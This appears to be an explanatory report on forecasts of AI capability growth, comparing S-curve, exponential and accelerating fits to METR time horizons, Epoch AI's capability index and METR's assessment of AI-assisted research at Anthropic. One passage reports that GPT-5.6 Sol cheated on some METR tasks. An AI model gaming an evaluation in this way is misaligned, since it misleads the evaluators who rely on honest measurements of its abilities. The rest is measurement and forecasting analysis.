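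h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

For a model that does not reason, the second part is zero and the bracket equals 1, while for one that does, reasoning multiplies the base model's capability. The authors chose multiplication because reasoning is useless without a strong base model but greatly boosts the capability of a strong one. In their preferred version, base capability and reasoning capability each follow a sigmoid over time.

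They fitted this model to the record of successes and failures on METR's tasks, not to the time horizons calculated from it. The fit put the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview appeared. It put the one for reasoning capability at 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the inflection point of the single sigmoid. In this account, larger models and more data drove exponential growth until they became too expensive, and reasoning then took over.

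The November 2024 date is less certain than it looks. After October 2024, almost every model in the sample reasons before it answers (Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work either way), so the data almost always show the product of the two parts rather than the base alone. The horizons could be much the same whether the base levelled off while reasoning improved sharply or the base kept improving while reasoning helped less. The fit can separate the two parts mainly because the authors assumed that each follows a sigmoid. They acknowledge that multiplying the parts needs much more validation, and that developers publish too little for a finer breakdown.

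The turning-point date for reasoning is also weak because it falls more than six months after the newest model in the sample. The estimate therefore relies on the rising part of the curve, where small changes in the data can greatly change the fitted ceiling. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve.

### Stacked S-curves

The paper also proves a theorem about the product of several technologies that each follow a sigmoid, with inflection points evenly spaced in time. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, then at a gradually falling rate as one technology after another levels off, and it reaches a plateau after the last inflection point. Someone looking at the product could therefore mistake a series of temporary advances for a single exponential.

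The reason is that growth rates add when quantities multiply. Suppose there are three technologies, far enough apart that each has levelled off before the next one turns, and that each grows at a rate of 1 per unit of time in its early phase. At first the product grows at a rate of 3 and doubles every 0.23 units. After the first technology levels off, doubling takes 0.35 units, and after the second, 0.69. After the third, it stops doubling. On a logarithmic axis, the product's curve bends downwards long before the plateau, so the theorem's version of stacking predicts a visible slowdown.

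That slowdown comes from the theorem's simplifying assumption that all the technologies are already growing from the start, even those that will matter only much later. In the model the authors fitted to METR's data, however, reasoning contributes nothing until it exists. If every new method behaves like that, steady growth is possible. For example, if each method eventually multiplies the horizon by eight, which is three doublings, and a new one arrives every 21 months, the horizon doubles every seven months on average, as in METR's original trend. If new methods stop arriving, the horizon rises to the last method's ceiling and stays there.

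Aviation offers a precedent. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of technology, including propellers, turbojets and finally ramjets. Engineers improved each kind of engine until it reached its limits, and then a better kind replaced it. Ramjets reached their limits at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor, and the record still stands.

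An analyst who fitted an S-curve to the speeds of propeller aircraft could have predicted their limit correctly and still badly underestimated the speed of later aircraft. One who extended the rising trend past the last generation of engines would have overestimated later speeds. Neither could have determined from speed data alone whether a new generation of engines was coming. An engineer might have known, and so might an economist who could see that no country would pay for one. Ge and colleagues similarly conclude that the forecast for AI depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave that question to people with knowledge of the field.

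### The fit against later models

Evidence against the single S-curve existed before the paper came out. Seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, METR had posted a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models in the fit. That is 64 minutes above the estimated ceiling of 225 minutes. Even if the curve had already reached its ceiling, including this model would have raised the mean squared error from 27 to about 280. But the 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so Opus 4.5 could not refute the ceiling on its own.

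The next results were further away. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, and its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes after METR corrected its method in March. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed on 8 May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

These figures come from a larger set of tasks than the one Ge and colleagues used, so they are not directly comparable with the ceiling. In January 2026 METR recalculated its earlier results on the larger set, and its figure for GPT-5 rose from 137 to 214 minutes. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion would put it at just under six hours. Opus 4.6's figure is twice this adjusted ceiling, and Mythos Preview's is more than two and a half times the adjusted ceiling.

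METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested the figure for Opus 4.6 in several ways. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

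Other ways of drawing the curve of success against task length reduce recent horizons by up to 35%, which would leave Opus 4.6 at just under eight hours. Errors in the estimated task lengths are harder to correct for. METR roughly estimates that correcting them would reduce the leading models' horizons by 30%, but it cannot rule out 60%. Opus 4.6's horizon would have to fall by about half to reach the adjusted ceiling, and Mythos Preview's, at 16 hours, by more than 60%. Several corrections together might bring Opus 4.6 down to the ceiling, but bringing both models down to it is much harder, so the ceiling of the single S-curve was almost certainly too low.

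The seven-month exponential was also too low, though by less than the S-curve. Opus 4.6 appeared six months after GPT-5. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, a doubling every seven months would have given about six and a half hours by then, but METR measured nearly twelve. The two-part model did no better in the short run, since Ge and colleagues report that its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026.

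### The criticism and the conference version

Critics focused on the paper's timing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) claims that OpenAI and Anthropic debunked the paper by releasing new models on the day it appeared. Its verdict against the S-curve has held up. However, METR did not publish time horizons for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex until 20 February, about two weeks later, so there were no new horizons to plot on the day of release.

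Alexander puts the paper first in a list of cases where forecasters wrongly expected a trend to flatten. He writes that United Nations demographers have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and that official energy forecasters have made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. He accepts that every exponential must end at some point, but he objects to assuming that it will end just when somebody happens to be analysing it. He has his own rule of thumb for how long a trend should last.

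He also asks whether anyone who claims to model the process behind the trend has calculated obvious factors such as the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress. The two-part model includes neither. Its only inputs are an AI model's release date and whether it is a reasoning model, so it can't account for developers spending more on compute or using it better. If spending rose faster than before, the two-part model would be wrong even without any new inventions.

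Some of the criticism treats the curve as a firmer prediction than its authors intended. They wrote that they wanted to locate the inflection point, not to forecast accurately, and that the competing curves should be judged by how well they predicted new data. Within weeks, new data showed that the single S-curve had predicted less well than the alternatives.

Ge and colleagues do not appear to have answered Alexander in print. Their preprint, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially? A Competing Hypothesis*, was accepted as a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In the abstract, they still report that the inflection point has passed and still disclaim any rigorous forecast. The main addition is a call for stricter evaluation of AI forecasts and better academic discussion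 of them. The failed fit seems to strengthen the case for that call, but not the claim that the inflection point has passed.

### Whether growth depends on new methods

The idea of stacked S-curves does not depend on the failed ceiling. Epoch AI provided independent evidence that reasoning made a distinct contribution. In April 2026 it found strong signs of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. If one new method can raise the rate of progress that much, part of the long-run trend probably reflects how often such methods arrive. A forecaster who extends the trend then assumes that they will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues grant that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, which gives that assumption some support but does not guarantee it.

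The implications of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview for this idea are less clear. Their gains may have come from more training in reasoning, which would mean the S-curve for reasoning goes higher than estimated. Or they may have come from something new, which would mean another S-curve has begun. Supporters of stacking can explain either result, and they could explain almost any future measurement by adding a curve. To make the idea testable, they have to specify in advance which methods count and when each should level off.

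In Ge and colleagues' two-part model, reasoning reaches its turning point in June 2026, and the projected time horizon falls visibly behind METR's exponential trend after early July. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's public series ended in May with Claude Mythos, which was already at the limit of what the tasks could measure.

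## The view that growth is steady and steps up with new methods

People who see steady growth agree with Ge and colleagues that new methods matter, but they do not fit a curve with a ceiling. They plot either the logarithm of the time horizon or the ECI against release date, and see a straight line that became steeper around 2024, when developers began training models to reason.

### METR's doubling times

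In METR's first paper on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues compared three curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential with a doubling time of 207 days fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. They noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though they based that estimate on only six models.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1. METR expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks, increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

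| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The figures in the first row agree partly because METR did not run the oldest models on the new tasks and reused their old horizons. In the other rows, the new tasks make the line steeper by lowering the horizons of older models and raising those of newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two columns do not measure quite the same thing.

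The table also predates March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting and so cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction affects single horizons more than the trend. If the cut grew evenly from zero in early 2024 to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in the table's data, the doubling time since 2024 would rise from 89 days to about 93. Later estimates by others are about four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

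METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some times come from a few attempts and others are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, though the horizons changed much more. An error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole line on a logarithmic axis but doesn't change its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, an error that would change the slope. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured.

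Another possible distortion would make growth look too fast. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily more difficult beyond that. A tenfold jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through the easier range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes in February 2025, so part of the steep growth in 2024 may have been easier to achieve. But the growth continued in the harder range. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every 113 days, which is still far faster than every 196 days.

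In METR's table, each later starting date gives a shorter doubling time. Either a single change of slope in 2024 or a curve that has been bending upwards all along would produce that pattern.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI tested these possibilities in April 2026 on four measures, each plotted against release date. The first two were the ECI and the natural logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. The third was an index that combined several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath, using the same statistical method as the ECI. The fourth was based on WeirdML, in which a model writes code for machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The curves are listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

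| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two independent lines | Constant for reasoning models, and constant at another level for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one break | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
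| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Doubles at regular intervals |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as t approaches t₀ |

A statistical criterion determined whether a break in the piecewise curve improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. The reasoning split does not require a search for a break, because each model's type determines which line it belongs to. The two lines do not have to meet, so the split allows a sudden jump as well as a new slope.

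Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation to judge how well the curves predicted models they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later ones. It then added the next model to the fit and repeated this until the data ran out. The main score was the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI had chosen this six-month window beforehand as a compromise between a realistic forecasting distance and the shortness of the record. This is a fairer test than Ge and colleagues' comparison of fitting errors.

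The researchers repeated the analysis on four versions of the data. One contained only models that set a record at release, and another contained only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, partly so that a busy period of releases would not look like fast progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

A single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted poorly on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast. To test this ranking, Epoch AI left out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily series, and checked whether another curve then predicted better. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch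 AI does not give a precise growth rate.

So the study gives strong evidence that progress sped up on these three scales, and weaker evidence that it did so in one step. Splitting the data at reasoning models also relied partly on hindsight. By 2026 it was clear that reasoning models had mattered, but a forecaster in June 2024 had no reason to divide the data there and no reasoning models to fit the second line to. Developers also increased inference compute, made heavier use of reinforcement learning and introduced models that write out their reasoning within the same few months, so the release dates can't show how much each change contributed.

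WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. This would suggest that the speed-up depends on the kind of work. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change of slope.

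Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different horizon lengths, but that is better evidence for steady growth than for a general change of pace in 2024.

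In November 2026 METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results show how capable the models were at one point in time, and repeated measurements are needed to show how quickly models are improving at such work.

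### The pace of the ECI since 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, puts the rise at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to roughly five points, a steady rise of 14 points a year would double the horizon every 130 days, and one of 16.4 points a year would double it every 111 days, without further acceleration. Both doubling times fall between METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. This agreement with METR's figures is partly a result of the conversion, which comes from models that had both kinds of measurement.

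However, the public index does not rule out a gradual acceleration. Suppose the index rose at 7 points a year in mid-2023 and 14 in mid-2025. If the pace stepped up only once, it would still be 14 in 2026. If it rose at a constant rate, it would average about 16.5 between August 2025 and October 2026. Epoch AI's estimate matches the first case and OpenAI's matches the second. The two estimates differ by only 2.4 points over a year, or half a doubling of the time horizon, and they cover different periods and versions of the index.

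Both estimates, however, rule out a large acceleration. If the pace had doubled to 28 points a year in the autumn of 2025, the best public models would have gained an extra 14 points in twelve months, equivalent to almost three more doublings of the time horizon.

When the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, pointed to a graph on which the model was close to the ECI trend (*Misplaced panic over AI progress*). He considers the ECI the broader measure because METR's tasks cover little besides software. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that public models alone could support a one-off step at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but thinks Anthropic's internal index, which includes unreleased models, rules that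 out.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-off boost

A trend that steepened with a new method could flatten again once developers have exploited the method. A forecaster argued this early in 2026 in *METR Time Horizons*, which estimates that recent models' time horizons double every three and a half months, or grow about tenfold a year. The forecaster reasons that while reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, developers could multiply that amount quickly without spending much more in total. Once the share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

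In an invented example, reinforcement learning uses 1% of training compute, and its compute grows a hundredfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share reaches 25% after a year and would pass 100% after 17 months. From then on, its compute can grow no faster than the total, which is fourfold a year. If each tenfold increase adds one unit of performance, reinforcement learning's yearly contribution drops from 2 units to 0.6, even though the technique works as well as before.

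Before 2024, compute and time horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year. The essay treats the faster growth in horizons since then as a free gain, because compute costs did not rise any faster. The gain would remain even if the old pace returned. In two years at the faster rate, horizons double almost seven times instead of three and a half. That makes them about ten times as long as they would have been, which is equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate.

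The forecaster expected growth to slow during 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027, but thought progress could speed up instead if models became useful enough in research. Ord forecasts much the same timing.

The first results of 2026 were evidence against a slowdown. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, had predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours.

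Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and even on the trend since 2024 its horizon would have been just under 10 hours. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result is also compatible with a return to the seven-month trend.

Mythos Preview is stronger evidence of faster growth. Its measured horizon of 16 hours is three times that of Opus 4.5, and METR published the measurement 165 days after Opus 4.5's release. That is a doubling every 104 days, or fewer if we count only to the date the model was ready. Even if the true horizon were a third shorter than measured, the doubling time would still be under seven months.

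The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, doesn't settle the question, because the model cheated on some tasks and its time horizon depends on how evaluators score those attempts. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. Starting from Opus 4.5, a seven-month doubling would have given just under 11 hours by June, and an 89-day doubling about 28. The result is therefore close to the old trend if cheating counts as failure, and well above the new one under either of the other scoring rules. The new task set METR released in November includes much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

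A slowdown is easier to find at higher success rates. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 80% horizon rose sharply while developers were scaling reinforcement learning, then returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. One of them placed Opus 4.6 on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. This pattern fits the one-off explanation, but it rests on a handful of models, and METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar.

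OpenAI's records of real research work show a similar difference. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two groups gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changes, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude because 80% is far outside the recorded success rates, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the tasks they hand over. But the technology writer Ramez Naam also concludes, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's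 trend implied.

The slowdown had not appeared in the ECI or the 50% horizon by the autumn of 2026. The explanation for the earlier speed-up could still be right. Tom Davidson, who studies feedback loops in AI development, also attributes part of the faster pace to progress having become easier, and gives reinforcement learning as his example (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*). That boost may have faded while something else replaced it. Marcus suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that verify its work.

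Another candidate is the first stage of training, for which OpenAI has published the losses of a series of its models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads these losses as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and therefore that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. The loss improves again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2.

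If that reading is right, an older source of progress revived at about the time the boost from reinforcement learning was due to fade, which would explain why the line stayed steep. But the series comes from one company, which admits it had little unseen text on which to measure the loss. The series may also not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which would make the older and newer losses hard to compare. Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, while thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely.

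## The view that AI is now speeding up its own development

The ECI's steady pace since 2024 describes models that developers have released, but the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from models that only Anthropic's staff can use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the speedup to the company's use of AI in its own research.

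People still run AI research. Anthropic's staff use Claude mainly as an assistant, and METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. If METR is right, a loop of self-improvement has begun, but it still depends on people.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had reasons to expect a smaller number. It argued that returns diminish and progress depends on ever more compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints this argument in German.

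From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff looked for such an input at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by field, and past figures on the efficiency of its algorithms, hardware and data. METR also saw headcounts, lines of code, spending on AI agents and staff surveys broken down by team. It held about 15 interviews with key staff on topics set in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

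Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The benchmark scores are therefore Anthropic's own, and METR analysed them and asked what explained them.

### The slope of Anthropic's index

The central chart plots Anthropic's index, the AECI, against time. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as the others, METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. If the wait between internal use and public release grows, a chart by release date makes progress look slower than it is inside the company.

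METR estimates that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models. It also depends on one assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR considers that most of them fit the data about equally well. The harder the tasks that only the newest models solve are assumed to be, compared with the rest, the larger those models' lead. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer tasks to measure that lead.

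A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgement of about 2 therefore depends on more than the index, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project share that judgement.

The speed-up ratio depends on the old growth rate as much as the new one, and METR gives reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a company grows more slowly than its methods allow for two years and then catches up, its growth speeds up without any help from AI. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. In the first case, the estimate of 1.9 exaggerates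 the change, while in the second, Anthropic's own series may be the better guide.

### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic's estimates had been rising since the spring. Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6, scored 5.8 points above the old AECI line, a lead of four to five months at 15 points a year. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump since Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of the 50% time horizon, from about 12 hours to 87. METR's tasks were too short to test such a figure. On Anthropic's research tests, Mythos Preview completed two of three tasks rated at more than 40 hours.

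Opus 4.7 then scored close to the old line again, so the simplest explanation at that point was that Mythos was a single exceptional model. Mythos was a new family of models, larger than Opus, and a larger model can raise performance once without changing the yearly rate of progress.

Anthropic published the later estimates of the speed-up in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. It estimated 1.5 times or more in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR reached 1.9 times by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released.

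METR calls the unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training runs ended in July, in August to September and in September to October respectively. They are at the far end of the chart, where a few points have a large effect on the slope. A one-off jump can look like a steeper trend at first, but over time a jump leaves later models a fixed distance above the old line, while a steeper trend takes them further and further from it. The unreleased models made METR consider a lasting change more plausible.

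It is less clear how many independent observations they provide. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models, so dprkay infers that each pair came from the same first stage of training. The models in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If dprkay is right, the two models add little to the evidence from the public ones, and the case for a lasting change depends heavily on the remaining data points.

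dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A jump with no change of slope does not, which agrees with METR. On this version the AECI now rises about 25 points a year instead of 29. The two versions thus make similar forecasts for the next year, but they explain the past one differently, since part of the rise would then belong to the new family of models and not to faster research.

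### From faster to faster because of AI

Estimating how much of the speed-up AI caused requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, so METR examined the other inputs that could have changed the trend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more training compute than it did a year ago, but only a rise in the growth rate of that compute would make the trend line steeper.

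Late 2025 is harder to explain. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role then, and the timing supports this. A model can raise later scores only after researchers get it, change how they work and put the results into the next model. dprkay expects this to take a reasonably long time. The models that staff were using in the summer of 2025 would have had to take effect very quickly to account for a bend in October.

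Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, lists a hiring spree, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough as possible triggers of the speed-up. She summarizes METR's reasoning that any of these may have started it but none can explain why it has lasted. This argument works better against a single breakthrough, whose benefits developers eventually use up, than against hiring, which can continue for as long as the company can pay. One researcher METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

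METR nevertheless guesses that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. This is a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share. Interviews did suggest a plausible mechanism. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI assistance.

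Those extra experiments need computers to run on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, builds his objection on this point. METR excluded faster growth in the compute used for training, but research also uses compute to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety:

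rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 · C^0.45

L is research labour, by people or by AI, and C is research compute. Labour alone would have had to grow 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If compute grew in step with labour, doubling both would have been enough. Doubling labour without adding compute would raise the rate by 46%, so if both doubled, AI labour accounts for slightly less than half of the speed-up. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%.

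However, the share depends on the order of the calculation. If we add the compute first, it raises the rate by 37%, which leaves 63% for labour. The two inputs multiply each other, so no division between them is uniquely correct. If the company bought the compute because AI had made more experiments possible, AI is also an indirect cause of the compute's share. Tadepalli's separation is still useful for policy, because a regulator can limit research compute more easily than researchers' use of AI, and he draws that conclusion himself.

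Hiring remains a serious alternative explanation, because his formula treats human and AI labour alike. A workforce twice the size implied by the old trend would raise the rate by the same 46%.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI would therefore be speeding it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2. The table gives the same calculation for METR's whole range, with a 50% share for comparison.

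| Pace compared with the old rate | AI's factor if it caused 80% of the increase | AI's factor if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Uncertainty about the pace of progress affects estimates of AI's contribution at least as much as the dispute over AI's share of the speedup. If progress is now 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's contribution is modest whichever share is correct.

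METR also looked for obstacles that would stop the acceleration and saw no evidence of significant limits in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data over the next twelve months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it learned new details, and it has little confidence in the result. The loop could have begun without being able to sustain itself, and Davidson takes METR's findings as much stronger evidence for early automation of research than for runaway growth.

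### Staff polls, lines of code and the automation index

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects than a doubling. In informal Slack polls, where they voted by adding emoji to a message, they said in October that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in their own work, on average. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because faster work by individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up, for example, may still have to wait for a training run.

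METR had also criticised Anthropic's earlier surveys, whose results supported a more cautious view of AI's abilities. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, which used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. They agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence.

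The survey for Mythos Preview, which suggested a fourfold gain in productivity, met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question staff were given and how long they spent answering it. The estimates of fourfold, sixfold and twelvefold gains would form a trend only if staff had answered the same question with the same care each time.

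Records of staff output avoid the problem of self-report but have other flaws. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the code contributed per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the earlier level. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores their quality. Kwa (2026) nevertheless tried to estimate from this figure how much more research each researcher was getting done. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled research output per researcher under every standard economic model he tried.

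The models differ in how far researchers can replace other work with code. If research needed code and everything else in fixed proportions, eight times the code would mean eight times the research. If researchers write more code only because it now takes less effort, the gain is smaller. Kwa finds that research output still rises more than twofold in both cases, but this result depends on AI-written code being as good and as concise as what people wrote before. He says that the conclusion is his own opinion and that colleagues at METR disagree.

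Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of research and development that AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Ratings that were too high by the same degree throughout would distort the level of the index more than its growth. But some of the growth could come from the ratings if a newer model that gave higher scores was brought in during the six months, or if the models gave higher scores to work that resembled their own. An outside team could check this by rating a sample of the same work by hand.

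Even an accurate share does not directly measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people could spend all their time on the rest, they would finish the same work 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to double, most of the gain would have to come from help with tasks that people still lead. Some of what Claude leads may also be work that nobody would have done before, such as experiments researchers used to skip, which adds to the total without saving anyone time.

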